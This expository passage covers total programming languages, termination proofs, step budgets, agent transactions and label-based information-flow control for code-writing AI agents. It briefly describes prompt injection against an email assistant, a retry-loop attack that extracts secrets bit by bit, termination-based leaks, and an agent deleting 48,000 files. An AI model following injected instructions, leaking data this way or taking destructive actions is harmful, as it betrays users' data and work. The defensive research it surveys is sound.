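The equation resembles A = A → B, which left x x without a simple type. This conflict doesn't arise when all codes are numbers, because a number can be both the code of a program and its input. Polymorphism lets F-omega give types to some forms of self-application, so the equation by itself doesn't rule out every way of typing the diagonal program. The termination theorem does, because if both the diagonal program and its application to its own code had types, evaluation would produce one λy after another without end.

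The significance of the result depends on how an interpreter is defined. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, showed that nearly any total language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter under Brown and Palsberg's definition. A program's code can be a pair of an identifying number and a value of the program's type, and the interpreter just returns the value. Bauer called this an abuse of the definition and asked for a better one that would capture the good structure of Brown and Palsberg's interpreter.

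In *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, Ding and Zhang (2024) studied interpreters closer to the ones programmers use, which receive a program as text, check its types themselves, and return either a result or an error message. All codes then have the same type again, so the diagonal program passes the type checker and the contradiction returns. Their proof also assumes an operation that combines the codes of a function and its argument, which for text is little more than joining two strings. This is the version that applies to agents, because a language model writes its programs as text. An agent restricted to a total language could not write a complete interpreter for that language in it.

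System T can express something close to an interpreter for itself if the interpreter is allowed to stop before finishing. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown wrote a System T program that evaluates encoded System T programs for up to a given number of steps.

### Blum's size theorem

Even when a total language can express a function, the program may have to be enormous. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967, and *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), a blog post about total languages, explains what it means for programmers. The theorem holds for any total language L that handles numbers and for any rate of growth. If the rate is from n to 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for example, L can express some function whose shortest program has length n in PCF, the typed calculus with `fix`, but length at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ in L.

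A variant of the diagonal argument proves it. Pick a large number m, and let K be 2 to the power 2ᵐ. Only finitely many programs of L have K characters or fewer. Call them p₀, p₁ and so on up to p₍N−1₎, and define:

```
f(i) = pᵢ(i) + 1    if i < N
f(i) = 0            otherwise
```

The function f differs from each pᵢ at input i, so every program for f in L has more than K characters. Such a program exists, because L can store the N values in a lookup table. In PCF, a short program can compute f by listing the programs of L up to length K and running whichever one it needs with an evaluator for L. Only the digits of m make this program longer as m grows, so for large m it has fewer than m characters, while any program for f in L has more than 2 to the power 2ᵐ. The PCF program can be this short because it uses an evaluator for L, which cannot be written in L.

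Nobody would want to compute this f. The theorem guarantees only that bad cases exist, and *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* grants that a defender of total languages can dismiss them as irrelevant in practice. Its reply is a function that programmers do want, the greatest common divisor. One way to compute it is to keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger:

```
gcd(m, 0) = m
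gcd(0, n) = n
gcd(m, n) = gcd(m − n, n)    if m > n
gcd(m, n) = gcd(m, n − m)    otherwise
```

This clearly stops, because the sum of the two numbers shrinks with every call. But System T allows recursion only from n + 1 to n, and here the numbers shrink by varying amounts. A programmer can still write the function in System T by adding a hidden counter that goes down by one each time, but this makes the program slower and more complicated. Even so, according to the post, a better-designed total language could avoid much of this slowdown and complexity.

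### Turner's case for total programming

Turner, who designed the functional language Miranda, thought the losses were small enough to accept. In 1995 he proposed a total language with recursive functions and data types much like Haskell's. Each recursive call must be on a part of the original argument, such as the rest of a list or one branch of a tree, and the compiler can check this from the program's text. Every built-in operation must also return a value for every input, so 0 / 0 is defined as 0.

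In exchange, programs obey the rules of ordinary mathematics. In Haskell a programmer cannot assume that e − e equals 0, because computing e might never end. In Turner's language the equation always holds, and the order of evaluation cannot change a result.

Turner estimated that around 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already have the required form, and that many others can take it without becoming slower. Fast exponentiation is one of his examples. The usual version computes xⁿ by squaring x and halving n:

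```
pow x n = 1                           if n = 0
        = x × pow (x × x) (n / 2)     if n is odd
        = pow (x × x) (n / 2)         otherwise
```

The compiler would reject this, because n / 2 is not a part of n in the sense of the rule. So Turner first converts n into a list of binary digits, starting with the last, and then works through the list:

```
pow1 x []         = 1
pow1 x (1 : rest) = x × pow1 (x × x) rest
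pow1 x (0 : rest) = pow1 (x × x) rest
```

The calculation takes the same multiplications as before. Quicksort also breaks the rule, but a sorting method that first builds a tree follows it and makes exactly the same comparisons. Turner conjectured that with practice programmers would always find such a version, though he admitted he had no natural one for the greatest common divisor. The 80% figure is his impression from his own programming, and he reported no count to support it.

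He had a stronger argument about functions, as opposed to algorithms. If a programmer can compute an upper bound on the number of steps a program needs, the program can carry an extra argument that counts down from that bound, which makes the recursion acceptable. So if a function is missing from System T, then for any bound System T can compute, even one based on Ackermann's function, the function takes more steps than that on some inputs, and no agent could wait for the result. In practice, the objections to total languages concern programs that are awkward to write and programs for which nobody knows a bound.

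Interpreters are the least troublesome of these. Turner answered that a total language can't interpret itself but a slightly stronger total language can interpret it, a still stronger one can interpret that one, and so on. He added that the diagonal argument doesn't rule out writing a compiler for a total language in the language itself, because a compiler translates programs without running them. An agent that needs to test code could also use a tool that evaluates it outside the agent's own language.

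A harder case is a program that does stop but resists proof. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* gives the example of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns this loop:

```
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:  n = n // 2
    else:           n = 3 * n + 1
```

As of 2014, despite decades of attempts, no mathematician had proved that the Collatz loop ends for every starting number above 0. Python runs the loop anyway, but a total language accepts such a program only once its author can give a reason why it terminates, in a form the language allows. That reason may be long. The Collatz function has no practical use, according to the post.

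### Searching until something turns up

Agents run into unknown bounds mostly when they search. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the first month in which a wedding venue has a free Saturday. The venue's website has a calendar page for every month, however far ahead, and the agent writes:

```
month = this_month
while not has_free_saturday(month):
    month = next(month)
return month
```

If the venue has closed for good, no page will ever show a free Saturday and the search goes on forever. A total language rejects the program for that reason, even when the venue is open and the loop would have ended after three pages. It does accept a search with a limit:

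```
for month in next_months(24):
    if has_free_saturday(month):
        return Found(month)
return NotFound
```

This program solves a slightly different problem, because `NotFound` means only that nothing is free in the next two years. The agent then has to decide what to do. For a wedding, the limit does no harm and probably improves the program, since few couples would plan further ahead.

Other searches have no natural limit. An agent that tries one change after another until a failing test passes, or looks for a counterexample to a conjecture, cannot know in advance how many attempts it will need. A low limit may end the search before it succeeds. A limit of 10¹⁵ would satisfy any type checker, but at one attempt per second the program could run for more than 30 million years, so the guarantee that it stops would be useless to the user. Better language design cannot remove this dilemma.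 Turner explains in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* (2006) that full computational power requires unbounded search, and that by the halting theorem a language cannot allow such search without also allowing programs that may never stop.

A total language can still describe an unbounded search, provided that something outside the program controls how long it runs. In *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, McBride treats each recursive call as a request that the program issues but does not carry out. The program specifies only how to get from one request to the next, which takes finitely many steps. A separate total function runs the search with a fixed supply of what McBride calls petrol, using one unit per call. It returns the result, or "no" if the petrol runs out first. More petrol can turn a "no" into a result but never changes a result already found.

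McBride therefore calls it a "false confession" when advocates of total programming admit to giving up Turing-completeness. The language can express every computation, and the system around it determines how far each one runs. For the venue search, the harness could supply petrol for 24 months, ask the user after a "no", and then supply more. Each run is certain to stop, but the type checker doesn't limit how many runs the harness starts.

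## Running time, step budgets and termination proofs for single programs

Every program in a total language terminates, but some would run for longer than the universe has existed. In the simply typed lambda calculus, such a program can fit on one line. Anyone who runs agents' programs therefore needs a time limit as well, which makes it less clear what the restricted language adds.

### A tower of twos

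Just as n 2 computes 2ⁿ, applying any Church numeral m to another numeral n gives nᵐ. Application groups to the left, so a row of twos grows like this:

```
2 2        =  2^2       =  4
2 2 2      =  4 2       =  2^4   =  16
2 2 2 2    =  16 2      =  2^16  =  65,536
2 2 2 2 2  =  65,536 2  =  2^65,536
```

The last number has 19,729 digits, and a Church numeral contains one copy of f for every unit, so no computer could store the result. A program with a small result can also be slow. The term `2 2 2 2 2 not True` negates True 2^65,536 times and returns True. At a billion negations per second, that would take more than 10^19,700 years.

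All these terms have simple types. The rightmost 2 has type Nat, its neighbour has type Nat → Nat, the next has type (Nat → Nat) → (Nat → Nat), and each further type is twice as long as the one before. Every 2 is written the same way but has a different type. The podcast episode *The curious case of exponentiation in simply typed lambda calculus* points out that no typed program can raise a number to its own power. That program would be λx. x x, and a single variable cannot have two types. The height of the tower therefore can't be an input, and every extra level takes a longer program.

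Such terms are common among large random terms. The order of a type measures how deeply arrows nest on its left side, so o has order 0, o → o has order 1, and Nat has order 2. Arnold Beckmann showed that the longest evaluation of a term of order k can reach a tower of k exponentials in the term's size. *Almost Every Simply Typed λ-Term Has a Long β-Reduction Sequence* (Asada, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) proves that, given fixed limits on the types and the number of variables, the share of terms whose longest evaluation reaches at least a tower of k − 1 exponentials approaches 100% as terms get larger. A large random term almost surely contains a slow one, much as random typing eventually produces any given word. The theorem shows that the type rules do nothing to keep slow programs out. It is weak evidence of how often an agent would write one, because nobody writes programs at random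 and an interpreter may avoid the longest evaluation.

### Statman's theorem

An evaluator could return True for `2 2 2 2 2 not True` without applying `not` 2^65,536 times, because that number is even. Statman (1979) proved in *The typed λ-calculus is not elementary recursive* that no such shortcut works in general.

Statman showed that no elementary recursive program can decide whether two simply typed terms evaluate to the same result. *The Safe Lambda Calculus* (2009) defines a program as elementary recursive if a tower of exponentials of some fixed height bounds its running time on inputs of length n. The height can't grow with n, so whatever height a designer picks, any program that decides equality will exceed the bound on some pairs of terms.

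Nguyễn (2023), in *Simply typed convertibility is TOWER-complete even for safe lambda-terms*, shows that the problem stays this hard even if the only question is whether a program returns True. He also describes a near-optimal evaluator that works in rounds, each carrying out every function application currently in the term. A round makes the term at most exponentially larger and reduces the maximum nesting depth of the applied functions' types by at least one. If that depth starts at d, the evaluator finishes in at most d rounds, in time bounded by a tower of d exponentials.

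The complexity of the types therefore controls the worst-case running time, and a designer could limit that complexity. For programs that return True or False, evaluation takes exponential time in the worst case if no type has an order above 4, and doubly exponential time if no type has an order above 6. Such a limit would not help much in a language like System T, where built-in numbers and recursion already allow short programs with enormous running times. *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (Haskell for all, 2020), by the language's creator, acknowledges the same problem in Dhall, a total language for configuration files. Compact Dhall functions can run for longer than the age of the universe, and the post includes an Ackermann function that makes them easy to write.

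### Proving that one program stops

An engineer can also let agents write in an unrestricted language and prove termination for each program separately. The usual proof uses a decreasing measure, also known as a ranking function, which assigns each program state a value that must go down with every round of a loop. If the values are whole numbers from 0 up, they can't go down forever, so the loop must end. In the subtraction method for the greatest common divisor, the sum of the two numbers is such a measure.

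Finding a measure can take some thought. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use this loop as an example:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If y starts out negative, x grows at first. From x = 1 and y = −2, x takes the values 3, 4, 4, 3 and 1 before it reaches −2 and the loop ends. No measure of the form ax + by + c can prove that the loop always ends. Each round lowers the measure by ay − b, which is positive for every y only if a is 0 and b is negative. The measure is then by + c, which drops below 0 as y grows, even though the loop may still be running if x started out large.

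A pair of numbers does work. The first is 1 − y as long as y ≤ 0 and 0 after that, and the second is x. Pairs compare like words in a dictionary, by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second:

```
(3, 1) → (2, 3) → (1, 4) → (0, 4) → (0, 3) → (0, 1) → loop ends
```

While y ≤ 0, the first number in the pair decreases and x can change in any way. Once y is positive, the first number stays at 0 and x decreases. Pairs of whole numbers can't decrease forever in this order either.

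Every terminating program that makes no random choices has a decreasing measure, but no algorithm can find one in every case, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Still, analyzing programs individually can accept some that a type system rejects. Simple types exclude the Y combinator, but the analysis in *Call-by-value Termination in the Untyped lambda-calculus* (2008) proves that particular programs using it terminate.

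A harness that rejects programs when its prover finds no proof still restricts its language to the programs the prover can handle. This restriction is also harder to learn than a type rule, because a small change to a loop may prevent the prover from finding a proof.

### Language models as termination predictors

Language models can do part of this work. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five models the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of a 2025 software verification competition. About two thirds of the programs stop on every input. The models had to answer that a program always stops, that it can run forever, or that they didn't know. A model that answered "can run forever" also had to prove this with a graph of program states containing a cycle, and a separate tool checked the graph.

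In the competition, a correct "always stops" earns 2 points, and a correct "can run forever" with a valid proof earns 1. A wrong "can run forever" loses 16 points, a wrong "always stops" loses 32, and "unknown" scores zero. Sultan and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers per program and counted any disagreement as "unknown".

| Model | Score | Correct "can run forever" answers with a valid proof |
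|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 27.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, would have come second and third in the competition, behind the specialized tool PROTON. Voting mattered a great deal for weaker models. Qwen3-32B scored just 225 with single answers. Scores fell as programs got longer. GPT-5 made most of its errors on multithreaded programs and almost none on ordinary loops, arrays and recursion, which is encouraging for the short scripts that agents usually write. In an easier, earlier test in *CWM* (2025), on C programs translated into Python, about 94% of first answers from CWM and Qwen3 were correct.

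The models were much worse at proving their answers. Most of the rejected proofs had the right format but described an endless run that the checker did not accept. The models did better when they could instead state a condition on the inputs, such as "x < 0 and y = 0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition on its first try 87% of the time on 40 short programs, and 77% of the time on 40 others whose conditions involved products or squares. The competition's rules also didn't require a proof for an "always stops" answer, which is the answer a harness would rely on. A high score therefore shows that a model is usually right about termination, but not that it could justify its answer for a particular program.

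Li and colleagues close this gap by having a model propose a decreasing measure and a conventional verifier check it. Their system, Rainfall, marks four places in the program where the model must add code that computes the measure and asserts that it decreases. Rainfall first confirms that the model has not altered the original program, since changing x − y to x − 1, for example, could make the proof easier. If the verifier finds a state where an assertion fails, the model receives that state and tries again, with a limit of six attempts.

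For the loop above, the model proposed a two-phase measure in which −y decreases until it is negative, and then x − 2 decreases. The verifier rejected it with the starting values x = 1 and y = 1, for which −y and x − 2 are both already negative but the loop runs another iteration. The model replaced x − 2 with x, and the verifier accepted the proof.

Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Rainfall proved termination for 333 of 358 single-loop programs that do stop. The newest version of PROTON proved 311, and the two tools together proved 346. In one of the two test sets, at least three of Rainfall's nine failures occurred because the verifier needed more than a minute to confirm a correct measure. Successful proofs took about 57 seconds on average, which may be acceptable before a large batch of payments but not for a script that would have finished in one second.

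### Timeouts and step budgets

The simplest protection is to stop the program from outside. A timeout ends it after a fixed time. A step budget, like McBride's petrol, counts down as the program runs and stops it at zero. A step budget stops the same program at the same point on every machine, while a timeout's stopping point depends on how busy the machine is. But a program waiting for a slow tool takes no steps, so only a timeout will end the wait.

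A harness can limit spending in the same way. *Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 incidents in which agents overspent their budgets, and presents a spending cap written in Rust. The cap uses affine types, which allow a program to use a value at most once, so code cannot spend the same part of the budget twice. The cap limits the damage whatever caused the overspending. If an attacker tricks the agent into making needless tool calls, for example, it limits how much they cost but does not prevent the attack.

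One argument against a restricted language is that a timeout makes it unnecessary. Timeouts work for every program in every language, need no proof, and don't limit what the agent can express.

One reply is that a timeout can interrupt a program halfway through its work. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills:

```
for bill in unpaid_bills():
    pay(bill)
    mark_as_paid(bill)
```

If the harness stops the program after `pay` but before `mark_as_paid`, the supplier has the money and the company's records still list the bill as unpaid. The next run may pay it again. A timeout also gives the user no way to know in advance whether a program will finish. When a program reaches a five-minute limit, the user learns that it needs more than five minutes, but not whether it would ever have finished.

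Neither reply does much to support the restricted language. The bill-paying program runs through a finite list, so a total language would accept it, but a slow bank could still push it past the time limit. The restriction prevents only the interruptions that endless programs cause. With a termination proof, we know in advance that a program will end, but not when. The type checker accepts `2 2 2 2 2 not True`, and in practice only a timeout will stop it. Every system therefore needs a timeout. If a program times out in the restricted language, we know it was slow rather than endless, so some larger budget would have been enough, though knowing this doesn't help if the program needs centuries.

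### Undoing half-finished work

Databases have long guarded against half-finished work with transactions, groups of steps that either all take effect or all have no effect. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to agents. A series of tool calls commits, which makes its effects final, only if it meets the conditions of the task. Otherwise the system either rolls the effects back by restoring an earlier state, such as the old version of a file, or compensates for them with a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund.

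Some actions allow neither. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the system can cancel the hotel and the car, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend the email. The system therefore treats tools differently depending on what it would take to undo their effects. It lets reservations go ahead at once and stores a way to cancel each one. It holds emails and money transfers until the whole transaction commits, and meanwhile reports them to the agent as queued.

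They tested this with 500 workflows that failed before they should have sent an email, some of them because of timeouts. Without transactions, all 500 emails went out. Compensation alone let 400 through, because it acts only after an email has been sent. Atomix let none through, and it still delivered all 500 emails from workflows that succeeded. But it let 300 through when the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool as reversible, so the protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

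Another test reproduced the problem with the bills, in which a tool acts but its reply never arrives. GPT-4.1 worked on 30 customer-service tasks for an online shop while 10% of tool calls failed in this way. It finished 63% of the tasks cleanly with Atomix and 30% without transactions. Restoring a saved state and replaying the steps achieved 57%, and with so few tasks the difference from Atomix could easily be chance. Replaying is riskier for emails, though, as it let 200 of the 500 through in the email test.

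In the bill-paying program, Atomix would hold the payments until the end, so a timeout before then would leave no bill paid and the records unchanged. But the program couldn't use the result of a payment, such as a reference number, because the payment wouldn't have happened yet. If a transaction contains several payments, the first may go through and the second fail. Atomix can't prevent this, because that would require the banks' systems to support joint commits. Making each bill its own transaction would limit the damage.

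Researchers disagree about when to check such a group of actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) validates the combined effects just before releasing them. *POLAR* (2026) criticizes several earlier systems for letting people review the steps for undoing an action only after the agent has acted, and argues for showing those steps beforehand.

Transactions make it much safer to interrupt a program in any language, which weakens the best argument against relying on timeouts. A time limit is still necessary, because an endless program never commits, and in Atomix it can hold up other agents that need the same resources until a timeout ends it.

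### Types that bound the running time

Some type systems calculate an upper bound on a program's running time before it starts. A harness could use that bound to refuse a program that might run too long, before the program makes any payments.

Amortized resource analysis treats the input as a supply of credits. Each element of a list carries a certain number of credits, every costly operation uses some up, and the type records how many the program needs. Take a program that reminds everyone on a list about a meeting and then logs the reminders:

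```
for person in people:  remind(person)
for person in people:  log(person)
```

Let each tool call use one credit. The reminder loop needs q₁ credits per person and the logging loop needs q₂, where both are at least 1. Both loops use the same list, so each person must carry q = q₁ + q₂ credits. The smallest solution is q = 2, so a list of n people leads to at most 2n tool calls. For 60 people the bound is 120 calls, so a harness with a limit of 100 can reject the program before anyone receives a reminder. The method is largely automatic because it needs only ordinary type inference and a solver for linear constraints like these (Grosen, 2023, *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types*).

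*Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (2025) builds the budget check into the typing rules. The checker computes a bound b along with the program's type and accepts the program only if b is no larger than the budget r. The paper mentions time-limited autonomous agents as one possible use.

Bounded linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard and colleagues published in 1992, limits how often a program may use a value. The tower of twos grows so fast because every 2 uses its argument twice, and that argument may itself be a function that duplicates its own argument. In bounded linear logic, the type of a reusable value sets a maximum number of uses, written as a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² + 3. Every program that passes the check runs in polynomial time. The simply typed term that computes 2ⁿ fails because it would have to use the function f 2ⁿ times, and no polynomial grows that fast.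 Programmers don't always have to write the limits themselves. *From bounded affine types to automatic timing analysis* (2013) describes how a checker for one such system can calculate them by solving numeric constraints.

Type systems for polynomial time reject more programs than a total language does, including some that an agent might want. Suppose a customer has ten open invoices and sends one payment without saying which ones it covers. An agent could try every combination of invoices until one adds up to the payment. There are only 1,024 combinations, so this takes a fraction of a second. A total language accepts the program, but a type system for polynomial time rejects it because each additional invoice doubles the number of combinations.

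Other programs are fast for reasons the type system can't express. According to *Liquid Resource Types* (2020), automatic methods usually handle only certain families of bounds, and more flexible methods require proofs written by hand. Early automatic systems could find only linear bounds. *Towards Automatic Resource Bound Analysis for OCaml* (2016) extended them to polynomial bounds for programs that pass functions as arguments. *Liquid Resource Types* also allows exponential bounds and bounds that depend on particular values, if the programmer adds annotations to the data types. In such a system, the invoice search could have a bound proportional to 2ⁿ for n invoices. A harness could then run the search for ten invoices and refuse it for sixty, which would take more than 36,000 years at a million combinations per second.

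## Why stopping and being safe are different properties

The command `delete_folder("/home/anna")` finishes within seconds and may destroy years of work. A web server runs for as long as the machine has power, and most servers harm nobody. Programs come in all four combinations:

| | Stops | Never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Print today's date | Answer each query that arrives |
| Harmful | Delete a folder | Send spam to one address after another |

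Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reports that an agent in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A total language would not rule out such an accident, because deleting every file on a finite list takes only a bounded loop.

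Banning endless programs cannot prevent any violation of a safety property. A violation always happens after finitely many steps, say 500, and a total language can express a program that takes the same 500 steps, does the same harm and then stops. Conversely, `while True: pass` runs forever but violates no rule about emails, files or payments, because it never touches them.

### Undecidable questions in total languages

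Termination might still make other properties easier to check. The earlier proof that no checker can always recognize a program that leaks the inbox relied on a computation, `mystery`, that might never stop. In a total language `mystery` always stops, so the program always leaks, and a checker can reject it.

A small change brings the problem back. Let P be any Python program that takes no input, and consider this:

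```
def report(n):
    if stops_within(P, n):
        send_email(outsider, inbox)
```

The function `stops_within` simulates P for n steps and returns True if P has finished by then. The simulation is a for-loop with n rounds, so `report` always stops. But `report` sends the email for some n if and only if P eventually stops. A checker that could decide whether `report` is harmless for every n would therefore solve the halting problem.

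*Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a primitive recursive function returns 0 on every input. System T can express all these functions, so the question is undecidable for System T programs too. Limiting programs to polynomial time doesn't make the question any easier, because `report` runs in polynomial time if n is the length of an email that the agent reads.

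For a single value of n, anyone can find the answer by running `report(n)` in a sandbox. The same work shows that, for a fixed set of inputs, an algorithm can decide whether any given primitive recursive function ever returns 0 on that set if and only if the set is finite. An agent's script often runs once and takes no arguments, but the results of its tool calls are inputs too. A script that reads an email has to be safe for every email somebody might send.

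Rice's theorem does not carry over to total languages unchanged. "Returns 0 on input 5" is a property of a program's behaviour, and in a total language a checker can decide it by running the program. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, shows that the decidable properties are exactly the combinations of two kinds of condition. The first kind fixes the program's outputs on finitely many inputs. The second limits how complicated the outputs may be. It requires that, for every n, some program numbered at most h(n) produces the same first n outputs, where h is a slowly growing function chosen in advance. A checker can decide this for program number i because the program itself meets the condition once h(n) reaches i, which leaves finitely many cases to test. "Never emails an outsider, whatever the input" is not a combination of these conditions, so no checker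 can decide it for every program.

Guaranteed termination does help users compare programs. Suppose an agent rewrites a script and the user wants to know whether the new version does the same as the old one. In a total language, where every program terminates, running both versions on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reveal any difference. In an unrestricted language, one version may return 7 on input 3 while the other runs forever, and a tester can't establish that difference by waiting. Testing can't confirm in either language that the two versions agree on every input.

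A checker can answer such questions automatically only if the language is much weaker. One example is the pure simply typed calculus with all numbers at one base type, which cannot express subtraction. Every function of one number in this language is an extended polynomial. For inputs from 1 upward, it is an ordinary polynomial with no negative coefficients, and such a polynomial can be 0 at n = 1 only if all its coefficients are 0. A checker can therefore determine whether a program always returns 0 by running it on two inputs, 0 and 1.

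The alternative is to keep a stronger language and require annotations. This script pays bills up to a limit of 500 dollars:

```
spent = 0
for bill in bills:
    if spent + bill.amount <= 500:
        pay(bill);  spent = spent + bill.amount
```

A programmer or the model can add the claim that `spent` is the total paid so far and never exceeds 500. A checker then confirms that the claim holds at the start and that each round of the loop preserves it. This argument doesn't depend on the loop ending, so it would work equally well for an agent that waits for new bills forever.

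### Where termination matters

Termination matters when a requirement is that something good happens, such as availability, which means that a service responds when people need it. If a support agent handles requests one at a time, one request that sends it into an endless loop blocks everyone waiting behind it. If the program for each request always stops in reasonable time, the service itself can run forever and still answer everyone.

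Many verification methods prove only that if a program stops, its result is correct, which isn't enough to show that an agent reaches its goal. For example, the program `while True: pass` satisfies the requirement "if this program stops, it has paid every bill" because it never stops. To conclude that the bills get paid, we also need a proof that the program stops.

Languages for writing proofs depend on termination even more. In proof assistants such as Agda, a statement is a type, and a proof is a program of that type. For example, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If the language included `fix`, the endless program `fix (λx. x)` could have any type and so prove any statement. Suppose an agent must attach to each email a proof that the address belongs to the company. It could attach this loop for any address, and the type checker would accept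 it. The proof language therefore has to exclude such loops even if the agent's action language allows them.

Whether a program stops can also reveal a secret:

```
while balance > 10000: pass
print("done")
```

Anyone who sees "done" learns that the balance is at most 10,000. This version, for balances in whole dollars, reveals the exact amount:

```
for i in range(10**9):
    while i == balance: pass
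    print("tick")
```

The program prints one tick per dollar and then hangs. Many tools that check programs for leaks ignore leaks through termination. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, describe this as the trade-off for a security condition loose enough to allow ordinary while-loops. The tick program leaks small secrets quickly, but each additional bit doubles the time it needs, so in practice it could not reveal a long random password.

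A total language excludes both programs. But a programmer could replace the endless loop with a very slow computation such as `2 2 2 2 2 not True`, and an observer would see the same ticks followed by the same silence. Closing this leak in practice requires controlling running time as well as termination.

### Labels in the LLMbda calculus

Noninterference is the property that secret or untrusted inputs cannot influence outputs they are forbidden to reach. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of it for a language that does not ensure termination. The language, called the LLMbda calculus, is an untyped lambda calculus for writing agents. It allows self-application, and its library includes a Y combinator. One example uses the combinator to ask a model for a program and, if the program has a syntax error, send back the error message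 and ask again. GPT-5.2 needed three rounds to write a factorial function in the unfamiliar language.

A program in the calculus can send a message to a model, receive the reply, and clear the conversation. It can also fork the conversation, which means working in a temporary copy and discarding it afterwards. If the model's reply contains code, the program can run that code.

Every value carries a label. In the basic version a value can be untrusted (U), secret (S), both or neither. The interpreter updates the labels as the program runs:

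- A result carries the labels of the data that went into it.
- If a program chooses between two branches by looking at a secret, everything it computes inside the chosen branch is secret too.
- A conversation carries the labels of all messages in it, and the model's replies carry the label of the conversation, as does everything computed by code in those replies.

A tool can check labels before it acts. In the example of the email assistant that obeyed a disguised instruction, the incoming message is untrusted. Once the model has read it, the conversation is untrusted too, and so is any address that the model's code then passes to `send_email`. If `send_email` accepts only trusted addresses, the program stops at that call. The agent can keep the main conversation trusted by having the model read the message in a fork of the conversation, though the summary that comes back is still untrusted.

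The hard case is a branch that the program does not take:

```
tell the model: "x is false"
if secret:  tell the model: "x is now true"
ask the model: "What is x?"
```

The interpreter could mark the conversation as secret when the second message goes out, but that happens only if `secret` is true. If it is false, nothing marks the conversation, so the answer "false" counts as public and anyone who sees it knows the secret. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL, an earlier defence that also tracks labels, has this kind of gap in how it handles variables. LLMbda closes this gap by stopping the program as soon as a branch that depends on a secret tries to add to a public conversation.

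This prevents the false answer from revealing more than the stop does, but the stop also depends on the secret. The program halts with an error if `secret` is true and finishes normally if it is false. LLMbda's theorem allows this kind of leak.

### The theorem and what it concedes

A language model's replies are partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Suppose two starting states differ only in data that an observer is not allowed to see. Full noninterference would require every outcome visible to that observer to have the same probability from both states.

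Termination-insensitive noninterference requires less. There must be a single set of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, that gives every visible outcome at least the probability it has in either case. For example, suppose a program answers a loan application, and the applicant's secret file is either A or B:

| Visible outcome | With file A | With file B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
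| "Approved" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "Declined" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No result | 0.2 | 0.1 | |

The larger values add up to exactly 1, so the condition holds. The two columns could become identical if some of the runs without a result had produced one. If file A instead led to "Approved" with probability 0.7, the larger values would add up to 1.2 and the condition would fail.

The condition also limits how much an observer can learn. A standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the gaps between them, here half of 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.15. Garby and colleagues prove that this difference never exceeds the average probability of getting no result, which here is also 0.15. If a program always produces a result, that average is 0, so an observer cannot tell the two cases apart and the program has full noninterference.

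Adding simple types to LLMbda would not give full noninterference, because "no result" also covers runs that end in a failed label check. Types could exclude the endless loops, but the program that asks about x would still stop with an error for one value of the secret. Full noninterference would require both termination and a proof that no check fails.

The concession is small for a single run of a program that either gives its normal result or fails, because whether it fails reveals at most one bit. It becomes serious when something outside the label system reruns the program. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL retries failed programs from an ordinary Python loop that doesn't track labels, so an attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. In LLMbda the retry loop is part of the program, and its labels persist from one attempt to the next. A harness that automatically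 restarted failed LLMbda programs would allow the same leak.

The theorem holds for every LLMbda program and every observer. It makes no assumptions about what the model writes, so it also covers agents that generate and run code. The proof shows why programs don't need to terminate. It uses a second, imaginary evaluator that skips any computation once its label becomes invisible to the observer and substitutes an empty value. This evaluator never reads the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities in both cases. It also produces each visible outcome at least as often as the real evaluator, because it skips computations that might have failed or run forever. Its probabilities are therefore the common set that the condition requires.

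Garby and colleagues used Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, both to check the proof and to write the interpreter that runs the agents. The interpreter takes a maximum number of steps as input, much like what McBride calls petrol.

Some tasks need an exception, such as paying a bill that arrived by email, where the account number comes from an untrusted source. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` operation that marks untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem proves that endorsing data cannot expose secrets, but `endorse` does weaken the protection against untrusted instructions. One way to limit this is to endorse only a choice from a fixed list. If an agent sorts emails into eight categories and endorses only the category, an attacker can influence the choice but can pass on at most three bits.

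### The banking experiment

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Randori has the model write a plan as a program and test it in a simulated bank until it works. Randori then runs the finished plan on the benchmark's accounts. The model decides what to endorse while writing the plan, before it sees any untrusted data.

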